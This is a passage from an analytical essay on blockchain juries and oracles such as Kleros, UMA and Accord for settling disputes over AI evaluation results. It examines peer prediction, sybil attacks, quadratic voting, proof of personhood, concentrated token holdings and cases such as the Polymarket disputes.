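Kleros would therefore use peer prediction only in the early rounds of a case and return to a more attack-resistant rule on appeal. William George, who co-wrote the Kleros paper, has worked on combining the two. His June 2025 talk at the Ethereum conference EthCC, *Peer Prediction and Schelling-Point Oracles* (George, 2025), explored how Kleros could draw "surprisingly popular" answers from expert minorities while resisting attacks.

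### When honest voters often get it wrong

*Uncommon answers* develops a milder version of peer prediction for hard cases. The majority still decides the verdict, but the other jurors' forecasts determine how much a losing juror forfeits. A losing juror pays 60% of the full penalty if the others expected 40% support for that juror's answer, and 99% if they expected 1%.

In the example, the evidence is clear in 90% of cases and mixed in the other 10%. A careful juror matches the verdict in 99% of the clear cases and 60% of the mixed ones. A lazy juror who always gives the most common answer matches it in 89% of the clear cases and half of the mixed ones. If studying a case costs $10, the ordinary rule needs a fee of $15 and a penalty of $85.80. The milder rule needs a fee of $13.70 and a penalty of $90.80, but careful jurors lose close to the full penalty in about 1% of cases instead of 5%.

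These averages assume that jurors treat all cases alike. If jurors can tell that a case is mixed before studying it, the milder rule gives them a reason to guess. Studying a mixed case costs $10 and raises a juror's chance of a match by ten percentage points. That increase is worth $10.08 under the ordinary rule but only $6.82 under the milder one. Lesaege and colleagues warn that jurors may work on easy cases and guess on hard ones, and recommend that each court hear cases of similar difficulty. Kleros has also considered penalizing jurors who don't justify their votes, though a language model can now quickly write a plausible justification.

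Some disputes have more than two possible answers, for example if jurors can also call the test invalid. *Strategic behaviour and manipulation resistance in Peer-to-Peer, crowdsourced information gathering* (George, 2023) proves that when voters have to rank three or more options, they can sometimes gain by submitting a ranking that reflects neither their honest view nor their forecast of the result.

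*Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* assumes that cases take real work and that honest jurors will often reach the "wrong answer", so they lose money on some cases and have to make it back over time. Small juries limit how many people repeat the same work. The post rejects letting the market price of rival tokens decide every case because active traders would repeat that work too, having to study most of the recent disputes themselves.

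Instead, it proposes a fork that holders join only if enough others do. Each holder votes and names the smallest share of all tokens, including their own, that would have to leave for them to leave too. Suppose "yes" wins, and three holders with 10%, 15% and 5% of the tokens voted "no" and set thresholds of 8%, 20% and 40% respectively. Together they have only 30%, so the holder who wanted 40% stays. The other two have 25%, which meets both their thresholds, so they leave. If the case was just an honest disagreement, holders could set their thresholds high and the community would stay together.

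A commenter objected that jurors' best strategy would be to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. The reply, similar to Augur's case for forking, was that users will abandon a court that gives bad rulings, and its token will lose value. But users could recognise a bad ruling on a secret AI test only by doing the work that the jurors may have skipped.

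## Fake identities and what they do to the verdict

One person with enough accounts can outvote even careful voters. Premise 3 in the argument for staked voting is that extra accounts give no extra voting weight. Whether that is true depends mostly on how a system turns accounts and tokens into votes.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the attack in which one party presents many identities. The attack is possible because a computer on an open network receives only identities, such as cryptographic keys, and cannot directly tell how many people control them. A system that asks several participants the same question as a safeguard may therefore be asking one participant several times. In the 75% dispute, the developer could open 100 accounts and vote "yes" from all of them.

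### How much a split is worth

Suppose the developer has 10,000 tokens and either keeps them in one account or spreads them evenly over 100.

| Voting rule | Votes from one account | Votes from 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **One vote per account** | 1 | 100 |
| **One vote per token** | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Square root of the tokens in each account** | 100 | 1,000 |

Blockchain accounts cost almost nothing to open, so under the first rule the side that opens more accounts wins. The second rule, which both Augur's forks and UMA's votes use, removes that advantage. The third rule, quadratic voting, is meant to limit the power of the rich, since someone with 100 times as many tokens gets only ten times as many votes. But if the developer splits w tokens evenly over n accounts, they get n × √(w/n), or √(nw), votes, so using 100 accounts multiplies their votes by ten.

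Splitting a stake across several keys can still help a developer when jurors are drawn by stake. Accord gives each key only one seat per round, so a developer with 40% of a pool's stake under a single key could never fill two of the three seats on the first panel. With the same stake spread over many keys, the developer would hold a majority on about 35% of such panels, according to Schuh's formula. Kleros lets one juror hold several votes, so splitting a stake there changes nothing.

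Extra accounts can also help an attacker when token holders delegate their votes to someone else. In *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains*, Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar (2024) assume that these holders know nothing about the voters behind the addresses and pick one at random. With ten honest voters, an attacker with one account can expect 9% of the delegated tokens, and an attacker with 90 accounts can expect 90%. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that systems facing such an attack should prohibit delegation. Real holders probably choose by reputation or yield more often than by chance, which would weaken the attack.

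Finally, fake accounts can influence voters without casting a vote, for example by posting in UMA's public discussion channel. In the SchellingCoin example with 100 tokens, suppose a crowd of fake accounts lowers a voter's estimate of the chance of a true verdict from 60% to 40%. The voter then expects to lose 2 tokens by voting truthfully instead of gaining 2. Token counting doesn't protect against this, although voters could ignore anyone who doesn't prove how many tokens they hold.

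### Why square-root voting brings plutocracy back

*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the fees for filling and voting from extra wallets do not rescue quadratic voting from fake identities. The proof covers every rule that gives a wallet votes according to its balance alone, provided that at least one balance earns some votes. It assumes that anyone can open new wallets and that the system cannot tell which wallets share an owner. An attacker with a limited budget wants as many votes as possible. Each wallet may need a minimum balance and cost a fixed fee, and the attacker may also have to pay a one-off setup cost.

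If a wallet with balance *m* earns any votes, an attacker with *a* tokens can fill about *a*/*m* such wallets, and doubling the tokens doubles the number of wallets. The attacker's votes therefore grow at least in proportion to wealth. A fee for each wallet acts like a larger *m*, so it reduces the votes per token, but votes still grow at least in proportion to wealth.

For quadratic voting, Bennett and colleagues calculate the most votes an attacker can get:

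V = (a − p) / (2√c).

Here p is the setup cost and c is the total fee per wallet, both measured in tokens. The formula applies when any minimum balance is too low to matter. The attacker gets the most votes by putting c tokens into each wallet. With 10,000 tokens, no setup cost and a fee of one token, the attacker fills 5,000 wallets with one token each and gets 5,000 votes. An honest voter with 10,000 tokens in one wallet gets 100. Doubling the fee reduces the attacker's votes by only 29%.

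Bennett and colleagues examined the ten most recent votes, as of April 2026, from each of five blockchain projects, including Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on how to run it. Under one vote per token, an attacker would have needed tokens worth $302.6 million on average to match everyone who voted on a Uniswap proposal. Under quadratic voting, about $75,000 split across many wallets would have been enough, including fees. The same $75,000 in a single wallet would have bought only 0.38% of the votes needed. Giving each wallet votes equal to the fourth root of its balance, which shrinks large holdings even more, would have cut the attacker's price to about $1,300.

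These figures assume that honest voters keep their tokens in one wallet and that a visible attack doesn't prompt more of them to vote. Higher turnout would raise the price of an attack, but only an enormous increase would close the 4,000-fold gap. If all honest voters split their tokens too, votes would again be roughly proportional to wealth, and the main difference from one vote per token would be the fees.

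A system that cannot identify its voters can try to limit the power of wealth by counting accounts or giving large holdings less weight per token, but then it rewards people who split their holdings across accounts. Premise 3 is fairly safe for Augur and UMA only because they count tokens, which does nothing to limit the power of wealth. They therefore depend much more on premise 4, that no interested party can get a majority of the tokens.

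As one compromise, Bennett and colleagues suggest holding two votes, one by tokens and one under a rule such as quadratic voting, and requiring a proposal to win both. This works best when a failed proposal leaves everything as it was. A dispute over a payment has no such neutral outcome. If the developer won the token vote and the customer won the other, the contract would need a rule for breaking the deadlock, and whichever side that rule favoured would need to win only one vote.

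### False reports in CoEvalChain

CoEvalChain requires a stake from each evaluator but does not give larger stakes more weight when it filters and combines their scores, so extra accounts bring extra influence. Yang and colleagues simulated this with 100 existing scores for InternLM3-8B on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the scores with the same inflated number, applied CoEvalChain's filter and averaged the remaining scores. The simulation depends only on the share of false reports, so its results apply both to one party with many accounts and to a group of real evaluators who agree to lie.

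Without false reports, InternLM3-8B scored 71.90, behind Qwen2.5-7B at 72.46. With 10% false reports, its score rose to 72.70, enough to overtake Qwen2.5-7B. At 50%, the filter kept all 50 false reports but only ten of the 50 honest ones, so five-sixths of the remaining reports were false. The confidence interval also narrowed, so a customer who saw only the published figures would have thought the manipulated score was more precise.

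The filter works against a few careless evaluators, but it can fail against an attacker, who can make every false score the same while honest scores vary. Suppose five honest evaluators report 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and five fake accounts all report 76. The median is 75, and the median distance from it is 1. A filter that removes scores more than twice that distance from the median keeps all five false scores but only two honest ones, 73 and 74. The average of the remaining scores is 75.3, compared with 72 for the five honest scores alone. At its strictest setting, CoEvalChain's reward formula would also pay the fake accounts about 80 of the 100 tokens.

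Publishing the plain median of all the reports would protect better against a small attack. If ten of 100 reports are false and too high, the median moves only to about the 56th percentile of the honest reports. With 40 false reports it moves to about the 84th percentile, and with 50 the attacker can pull it above every honest report. The simulation does not estimate the cost of controlling any of these shares.

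An attacker would also have to get the fake accounts selected. CoEvalChain prefers evaluators with varied backgrounds, but an attacker could invent a different background for each account. It also penalizes frequent participation by dividing an evaluator's reputation by 1 + γt, where t is the number of earlier tasks and γ sets the size of the penalty. If γ is 0.1, an evaluator with a reputation of 90 and 20 earlier tasks scores 30, less than a newcomer with a reputation of 40. The penalty spreads work among more people, but it also helps anyone who can keep supplying new accounts. Somebody would have to check that the newcomers and their backgrounds are real.

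### A minimum stake for each account

The simplest check is to require money, as Accord does. Douceur proved that this kind of defence is limited, because someone with ten times the resources of the poorest acceptable participant can present ten identities. If the minimum is 1,000 tokens per account, someone with 10,000 tokens can run ten accounts and someone with 100,000 can run 100. One vote per account then becomes one vote per 1,000 tokens, as Bennett and colleagues' theorem predicts.

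A locked stake has one advantage over a computing puzzle, another common test of identity, because locked tokens cannot back two accounts at once. Douceur showed that if a system checks identities one after another, an attacker can solve a puzzle for one identity and then reuse the same computer for the next.

Requiring a minimum stake doesn't make anyone trust a new authority. An attacker whose lie goes undetected gets the stake back, so the main cost is having money tied up. An honest engineer with little money may be unable to afford that, while a rich developer can lend 1,000 tokens to each of its employees. Raising the minimum would shut out more honest people with little money. The system could try to stop the developer by charging more for each extra account with the same owner, but it would first need to know who owns which accounts.

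### One account per person

Douceur concluded that in a large network without a trusted authority to certify identities, sybil attacks are always possible in practice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that certifying people usually takes a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive, and that the authority must also cancel lost and stolen identities. "Proof of personhood" systems try to certify people on a large scale by giving each person one credential, in some cases without recording a name.

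In *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*, Gangemi and Manzano Kharman (2023) propose a dispute system built on this idea because they consider courts like Kleros only partly resistant to sybil attacks. Each judge would have one vote, and cryptography would keep it secret. To keep out duplicates, the system would use Proof of Humanity, a public list of people whom existing members have vouched for. But jurors drawn by stake in Kleros's Humanity Court settle challenges to that list. If they let in enough fake people, the proposed system would be vulnerable to sybil attacks too.

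World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises with a device called an orb. Users have to trust the company with their scans. World executive Trevor Traina told Fortune (2026) that the company encrypts the biometric data, sends it to the user's device and then deletes it, and that outsiders can examine much of its code. A dispute system would also depend on the orbs being secure. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) cites World's own white paper, in which the company expects determined attackers to fool or compromise some of them. A compromised orb might be able to issue credentials for people who do not exist.

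Most people don't have the credential. World had about 17.9 million sign-ups by April 2026, only about 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Regulators have blocked it in some places, and in January 2025 Biometric Update described the project as in an "ongoing game of hopscotch" with them. A jury on AI evaluations that required the credential could therefore lose many qualified people who live far from an orb or don't want a company to scan their eyes.

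Even a perfect scan proves only that a real person enrolled, not who controls the account afterwards. The Conversation reported allegations that black-market traders had persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and then sell their World IDs. The best evidence on this problem comes from Idena, a smaller network that Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied in detail. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman held its tokens, so both had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

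Idena launched in 2019 and gave each verified person the same reward. To stay verified, everyone had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes, every one to three weeks. This meant one person could rarely keep more than two or three accounts going. Idena also locked up 20% of each account's rewards. This made buying an account risky, because the seller might still have the key and withdraw the locked money, which would cancel the account.

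These defences worked against bots and ordinary account sales until at least May 2022. (Current AI models might well solve the puzzles.) But operators whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers" recruited real people to take the tests and kept the keys to their accounts. Many of the recruits may not have known what the keys were for. The reward was only $2 to $14 per session.

Ohlhaver and colleagues traced the money through the 31 largest groups of accounts and found financial ties linking them to 23 separate operators. By May 2022 these operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards, and three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. The evidence is indirect, consisting mainly of accounts that acted at the same moment and sent all their money to one place. But all 31 groups showed such signs, and there were almost no complaints of the kind a legitimate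 service would get from dissatisfied customers.

Idena tried to warn recruits by putting messages in the puzzles, with little effect. It had more success limiting operators' votes. From March 2021 it let operators register their accounts as a pool, which was cheaper to run but had only one vote. Pools with more than 15 accounts eventually held 61% of all accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Operators accepted this because they cared more about rewards than votes. A developer with a large payment at risk would care more about votes and would keep its accounts separate.

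The developer could probably afford the same tactic. If each recruit wanted $14, outvoting 5,000 honest people would cost about $70,000. Recruits might ask for more to cast a particular vote, but the developer could pay them much more and still profit from a $1 million contract. Bennett and colleagues similarly argue that personhood checks protect a vote only if buying enough credentials costs more than the attacker would gain. Quadratic voting has the same weakness even when every voter is a verified person. A firm that divides 10,000 tokens among 100 employees gets 1,000 votes, the same number it would get with 100 fake wallets.

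Hired voters might even earn enough to cover their own wages. In *Secure, Scalable Proof-of-Stake Blockchains*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford describes an attacker who hires people to keep fake accounts verified, pays them from the income of those accounts and uses the surplus to double the number of accounts in each round. In a staked jury, that income would come from jurors' fees. A firm could let its recruits build excellent records by voting honestly for months, then tell them how to vote in the one dispute it cared about.

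Verified people may also leave the work to the same AI system. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's newer tools for banks include checks on AI agents. According to Axios, other companies are working with World on ways to verify that a real person approved an agent's action. Neither check would stop 31 real jurors from all approving the same agent's recommendation.

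### Professional credentials

A court for AI evaluations could instead admit only people with relevant qualifications. In Accord, the creator of a pool can require credentials, and chooses which ones to accept and from which issuers, but cannot change that choice later. When somebody joins, the program checks that an approved issuer gave the credential to the same key that holds the stake, and that it hasn't expired. It checks again before giving the juror a seat. Cryptographic proofs could let jurors show that they are qualified without revealing their names.

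An attacker who wants 31 accounts now needs 31 credentials as well as 31 stakes. How hard the credentials are to get depends on the issuer. A professional society that interviews every applicant would be hard to fool more than a few times, but its checks would be expensive, and it would probably turn away some capable people who taught themselves or live in countries where it doesn't operate. An issuer that certifies anyone who passes an online test would exclude fewer people but also stop fewer attackers.

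Everyone also has to trust the issuer, which could reject honest applicants, or go out of business and leave the pool to shrink as credentials expire. Schuh argues that such failures can stop a pool from working but cannot cause a wrong ruling, because the issuer has no role once a dispute starts. That seems right if the issuer disappears, but it is much less convincing if the issuer sells credentials to the developer's friends, who could then sit on the panel and vote for a false answer.

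Schuh also warns that a credential makes jurors more competent but not more independent. In AI evaluation the two goals may conflict, because many of the people who can judge a dispute work for companies that build AI models. If 60 of 200 qualified jurors with equal stakes work for the developer, they would hold a majority on about 21% of three-person panels. In an open pool of 10,000 people, the same 60 employees would hold a majority on about one panel in 9,500, but most people in that pool might not be able to read the logs.

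The court could exclude anyone who works for either side. It would need an issuer that knows each juror's current employer, and it would still have to decide whether to exclude contractors, shareholders and people who hope to be hired. Jurors could prove that they don't work for the developer without revealing their names. But the proof would be only as reliable as the issuer's records, and it would not show whether the developer had recruited a juror through someone else.

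## Voting weight in proportion to wealth

Augur and UMA count tokens instead of accounts, so their verdicts depend on who owns the tokens. Premise 4 in the argument for staked voting is that no interested party holds, or can cheaply buy, a majority of the voting weight. That premise could be false, because a few large holders might already decide most disputes, voters might have bet on the answer, or a rich outsider might buy enough tokens to win one case. In the 75% dispute, that outsider could be the developer.

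### A few large holders

Most of the evidence comes from UMA, which settles Polymarket's disputes. In their Wall Street Journal analysis, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed bets by mid-May. Summarizing the Journal's findings in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, Chepkova (2026) reports that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

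Bloomberg similarly found that nine anonymous wallets had a major role in disputes over nearly 2,000 contracts in a year, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*. One later dispute concerned a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the market's rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half of the votes on what "permanent" meant.

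These counts of wallets could be higher or lower than the number of people behind them. One person might own several of the ten wallets, or many people might have delegated their tokens to one wallet.

Small voters have very little weight. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed a vote in progress around June 2026, when 332 voters had committed 6.42 million tokens. Seventeen voters held 93.8% of those tokens. The other 315 held about 400,000, or 2% of all staked UMA. The holders of two-thirds of the staked tokens had not voted yet, so the final split may have been less extreme.

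Large holders have more reason to study a case and lose more if traders stop trusting UMA, so concentrated voting weight does not by itself make verdicts false. The risk of a false verdict is greater when a large holder also gains from a particular answer.

### Voters who have bet on the answer

The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. A voter with an account may not have bet on the case, but in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial interest in the result.

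A separate analysis by Barron's found many more conflicts. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, examined a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them (72%), UMA voters had live bets on the market they were deciding. A sample of 50 would normally be within about 13 percentage points of the true figure, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 72% and one in five. The two newspapers probably traced wallets or defined an interest differently. Both would miss a voter who bet from an account nobody could link to them.

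In all 36 disputes, these voters voted the same way as they had bet. They could have been voting to protect their bets, but an honest person who thinks the answer is "yes" would also bet and vote "yes". A better test would compare bettors with other voters in the same dispute, especially when the evidence was clear.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes in question "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Polymarket said voters who are wrong lose part of their stake, so they have a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever they have bet. It added that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the previous year.

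Polymarket's argument about penalties is weak. At the May price of $0.51 per token, someone with 100,000 UMA has $51,000 at stake. A wrong vote would cost them 0.1% of that, or $51, and they would lose nothing if the false answer won, so even a $1,000 bet would matter far more. The 0.21% figure is accurate as far as anyone knows, but it does not help the two sides of an AI contract already in a dispute.

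Lambur's argument is better, since a conflicted vote that doesn't change the result does little harm. However, a large voter can influence people without casting the deciding vote. In March 2026, Polymarket traders bet about $12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a UMA voter with about 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote on Discord, the chat service where UMA's voters debate. The odds of "yes" then rose as high as 96.5%, although there was no fresh news.

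Polymarket then declared that credible reports did not agree that the conversation had taken place. Dozens of UMA voters switched, and "no" won. They seem to have switched because of Polymarket's statement rather than the announcement that had moved the traders. Two voters who had bet on "no" also voted for it.

### Should interested voters stand aside?

UMA does not require voters to step aside when they have a financial interest in the outcome, as judges usually do. Osipovich and Kessler write that "nothing prevents" token holders from voting on bets in which they have a personal stake.

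A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to doing this regularly. UMA.rocks, a group to which token holders could delegate their votes, removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout told the Journal that the alternative to traders with conflicts was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout is partly right, because traders have a reason to read a market's rules closely. Similarly, the people who can read an AI evaluation's logs often work for AI companies. But a trader who finds evidence against their own bet has a reason to ignore it.

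A recusal rule would also be hard to enforce when voters are anonymous, because the developer could vote from wallets that nobody had connected to it.

Recusal also conflicts with UMA's voting threshold. An answer needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens, so none could pass if the owners of more than 35% recused themselves. UMA would have to exclude the recused tokens from the total. If holders of half the stake recused themselves, the total would fall from the 19.8 million tokens shown on the dashboard to 9.9 million, and 6.4 million tokens, worth $3.3 million at the May price, would be enough to decide the case. The rule would remove some biased voters, but it would also make it cheaper for an outsider to buy enough tokens to decide a case.

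### The Ukraine mineral market

In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a $7 million Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump. They chose "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. In *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, Jakobson attributed the premature result to a "whale", or very large holder. Schuh reports that this holder had about 25% of UMA's voting power and changed the outcome.

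With a quarter of the votes, the whale could not win alone. Under the 50% threshold that UMA used before it moved to 65%, the whale also needed a third of everyone else's votes. For example, if all tokens were voted and 40% of the other voters' tokens went to "yes", those voters would supply 30 percentage points, the whale would add 25, and "yes" would win with 55%. If the whale's votes were split in the same proportion as the others', "yes" would lose with 40%. A holder with a quarter of the votes could therefore change the result whenever between a third and a half of the other votes already supported the same answer.

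Some of the other voters might also have followed the whale to avoid a penalty, and no one can tell from the final tally which voters believed "yes".

At today's 65% threshold, the same whale would need more than half of the remaining votes, so its own votes could no longer make an answer win that only a minority of other voters chose. But it could easily block the true answer by voting against it. The true answer would then need about 87% of everybody else's votes, with abstentions counting against it, and if it fell short, the question would go to another round. UMA calculated that the higher threshold would have affected only six of its 291 votes in 2025, so most disputes evidently end with a large majority.

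UMA also restricted who could propose an answer. In August 2025 its developer, Risk Labs, announced a list of 37 approved addresses, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. The list included employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket, as well as users who had made over 20 proposals with more than 95% accuracy. Under *UMIP-189*, UMA's proposal for the new contract, Polymarket and Risk Labs can change the contract's code if both agree. Critics called this centralisation. The list may well have reduced bad proposals, but it did not reduce any large holder's share of the vote.

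A new voting token, POLY, could replace UMA. Polymarket's marketing chief confirmed in October 2025 that the company planned to launch it. According to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*, POLY was expected to have a role in disputes, but Polymarket had given no launch date. If POLY also had one vote per token, voting power would move from large UMA holders to large POLY holders. UMA was still used to settle disputes in early December 2026, when the market on Satoshi's bitcoin went to "final review", as EconoTimes reported.

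### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The most expensive dispute of 2026 about a single date may have been over Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings that was formerly called MicroStrategy. Polymarket took bets on whether it would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, at an average of $77,135 each. This was its first sale since 2022.

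The sale was worth about $2.5 million. Trading volume on the question was more than $60 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026).

People who had bet on "yes" pointed to the dates in the filing. One of them had bet $19,610 at about 11 cents per share and stood to collect about $200,000. The other side said nobody had confirmed the sale before the deadline. Traders challenged two proposals to settle the market as "no", and the question went to UMA's voters.

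Polymarket then told the voters in a bulletin that neither the company nor blockchain data nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation "does not qualify". While the vote was pending, "yes" shares cost 12 cents. UMA's voters chose "no" on 3 June. Versions of the market with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already paid out on "yes" without a dispute, so traders apparently accepted that Strategy had sold bitcoin.

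The analyst Eric Conner blamed whales, who he said "weaponize ambiguous rules" to save their own positions. He may be right, but The Defiant does not show how any large holder voted or whether one had bet on "no". Polymarket's bulletin explains the result at least as well. In it, Polymarket told every voter how it interpreted the rules, and a voter who remembered the Trump–Xi market would have expected the others to follow that interpretation. If so, Polymarket had more influence than any token holder, and it did not need to own tokens to have it.

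Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in New York on 3 July. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they mainly argue that Polymarket changed the question from whether a sale had happened to whether anyone had confirmed it in time. They claim breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want $1 for each of their "yes" shares.

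The same problem could arise with an AI contract. Suppose the contract pays if the model "reaches 75% by 31 May", and the evaluator runs the test on 30 May but publishes the score, 76%, on 2 June. The company running the voting platform could decide the case by posting its own reading of the deadline, even if the tokens were spread evenly among thousands of people. The developer and the customer would need to agree beforehand on who may interpret their contract.

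### Drawing jurors by stake

Kleros and Accord use stake to randomly draw jurors, so whether a large holder controls a panel depends partly on chance. Schuh calculates an attacker's chance of winning a majority on a panel with the Condorcet jury formula given earlier, replacing the jurors' accuracy p with q, the attacker's share of the pool's stake. An attacker with a quarter of the stake has a 14.1% chance of getting exactly two of three seats and a 1.6% chance of getting all three, and so controls the panel about 16% of the time.

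| Attacker's share of the stake | Panel of 3 | Panel of 7 | Panel of 15 | Panel of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.6% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 87.2% |

The formula treats each seat as an independent draw, but the true chances are slightly different in Accord, where the attacker has to spread the stake over many keys.

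Appeals work well against an attacker with a quarter of the stake, provided that the losing side can pay for them, but they help an attacker with 60%. If the first panel ruled against this larger attacker, three appeals would raise the attacker's chance of controlling the panel from 65% to 87%. In the earlier Accord example, all three would cost 545 USDC up front, about half of it in refundable bonds.

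These figures count only the seats that the attacker owns. An attacker needs fewer seats if some honest jurors make mistakes. Suppose honest jurors are right 70% of the time, independently of one another. Without an attacker, a panel of 31 reaches the wrong answer in 1% of cases. If an attacker with a quarter of the stake always votes for the wrong answer, each seat has a 47.5% chance of producing a wrong vote (25% from the attacker, plus 30% of the remaining 75%). The panel is then wrong 39% of the time, even though the attacker almost never has a majority of the seats.

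In disputes about AI evaluations, jurors may be right less than 70% of the time. If they were right 90% of the time, the same attacker would win far less often, because only 32.5% of votes would be false.

A large minority can also prevent a ruling by staying silent. By default, Accord requires two-thirds of a panel to reveal their votes and draws a new panel if they don't. After three failed attempts, the dispute ends without a ruling and the system refunds the fees. On a panel of 31, eleven silent jurors are enough to make an attempt fail. An attacker with 40% of the stake would get about twelve seats on average. Each silent juror loses 200 units per attempt, so eleven of them would lose 6,600 units over three attempts. If the contract lets the developer keep the money when there is no ruling, this might be a cheap way to win.

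In a token-weighted vote decided by a majority of votes cast, someone with a quarter of the tokens can be sure of outvoting everyone else whenever total turnout, including their own tokens, is below 50%. At 30% turnout, that person has five-sixths of the votes.

UMA's threshold prevents this attack because stakers who don't vote count against every answer. But the threshold is 65% of staked tokens, and most UMA isn't staked. In May the token's total market value was about $46 million at $0.51 each, which means there were about 90 million tokens. The dashboard showed 19.8 million staked, about 22%. Holders of roughly 14% of all UMA could therefore reach the threshold.

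### The richest wallets on Bittensor

Stake on Bittensor was even more concentrated than on UMA. *Bittensor Protocol* covers all 64 active subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. This group held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could have formed a 51% majority.

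Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun, who wrote the study, work for FLock.io, another project that combines AI and blockchains. They therefore had some incentive to find faults in Bittensor, although their data came from public blockchain records that others can check.

The 90% figure slightly overstates how concentrated control of the grading was, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who do no grading. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of about 66%. Larger and older subnets were generally less concentrated.

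Rewards followed stake more closely than they followed performance. Among miners, the correlation between rewards and stake was 0.50 to 0.80, compared with 0.10 to 0.30 between rewards and "trust". Trust measures how far validators agree about a miner, so it is at best an indirect measure of quality. The correlation with stake is also hard to interpret, because a miner's own stake does not appear in the reward formula that Lui and Sun reproduce. Successful miners may have kept their earnings staked. Validators' rewards follow stake because the formula pays them in proportion to it.

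On 13 February 2025, an upgrade called Dynamic TAO replaced the way Bittensor values its subnets. Lui and Sun left out all later data and called a study of the upgrade's effects a "pressing empirical task". Their figures are good evidence of how concentrated such a network can become, but weak evidence about Bittensor in late 2026.

They also tested a cap that ignored any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets do not exceed. The cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from a typical 1% to 2% to about 20%. Formulas that shrink large stakes more gently, similar to square-root voting, only doubled or tripled the number of wallets needed.

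A rich holder can get around the cap by splitting tokens over many wallets, which preserves the tokens' full voting weight. Bennett and colleagues found this weakness in such rules. A coalition of 20% of the wallets might therefore belong to one person.

### What control would cost a developer

The developer in the 75% dispute could try to win the vote by buying tokens. It would need 12.85 million UMA to reach the dashboard's threshold, which would be worth about $6.6 million at the May price, assuming existing stakers sold to it.

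If they refused, the developer would have to buy tokens that nobody had staked. Adding these to the vote would also raise the total, so the developer would need about 36.8 million of them to hold 65%. That is about 41% of all UMA, and would cost $18.8 million at an unchanged price. The price would rise as the developer bought, perhaps several times over, but it could sell the tokens afterwards, so its final cost would be whatever it lost on the resale.

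Nobody would spend that much to win a $1 million contract, but a large AI developer could afford it, and some evaluations matter more. If a failed safety test would delay a product by a month, at a cost of $10 million a week, buying control might be worthwhile even at the higher figure. The developer's investors would gain from the same verdict, and a fund among them that already held a large amount of UMA could vote without buying any more.

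An attacker who bought enough tokens to control the vote could use them in more than one dispute. In April 2026, UMA's process settled 230 Polymarket contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to Outlook Money. Volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, so the amount an attacker could win is much smaller, but it could still help pay for the tokens. Bribing other voters might be cheaper than buying their tokens.

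UMA's defenders would answer that traders might abandon UMA before the developer could unstake, which would destroy the value of the developer's tokens. If a false verdict cut the price by 20%, a developer with 12.85 million tokens bought at $0.51 would lose about $1.3 million. Other token holders would lose about $7.9 million, but that would not deter the developer. Even if the price fell to zero, the developer would lose no more than it had paid.

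There is also little sign that users leave. Polymarket kept using UMA after the Ukraine and Zelenskyy disputes. The Block reported that Polymarket's main platform had a record $10.7 billion in trading volume in June 2026, the month of the Strategy verdict. Traders may dislike the verdicts but stay because they have no better alternative.

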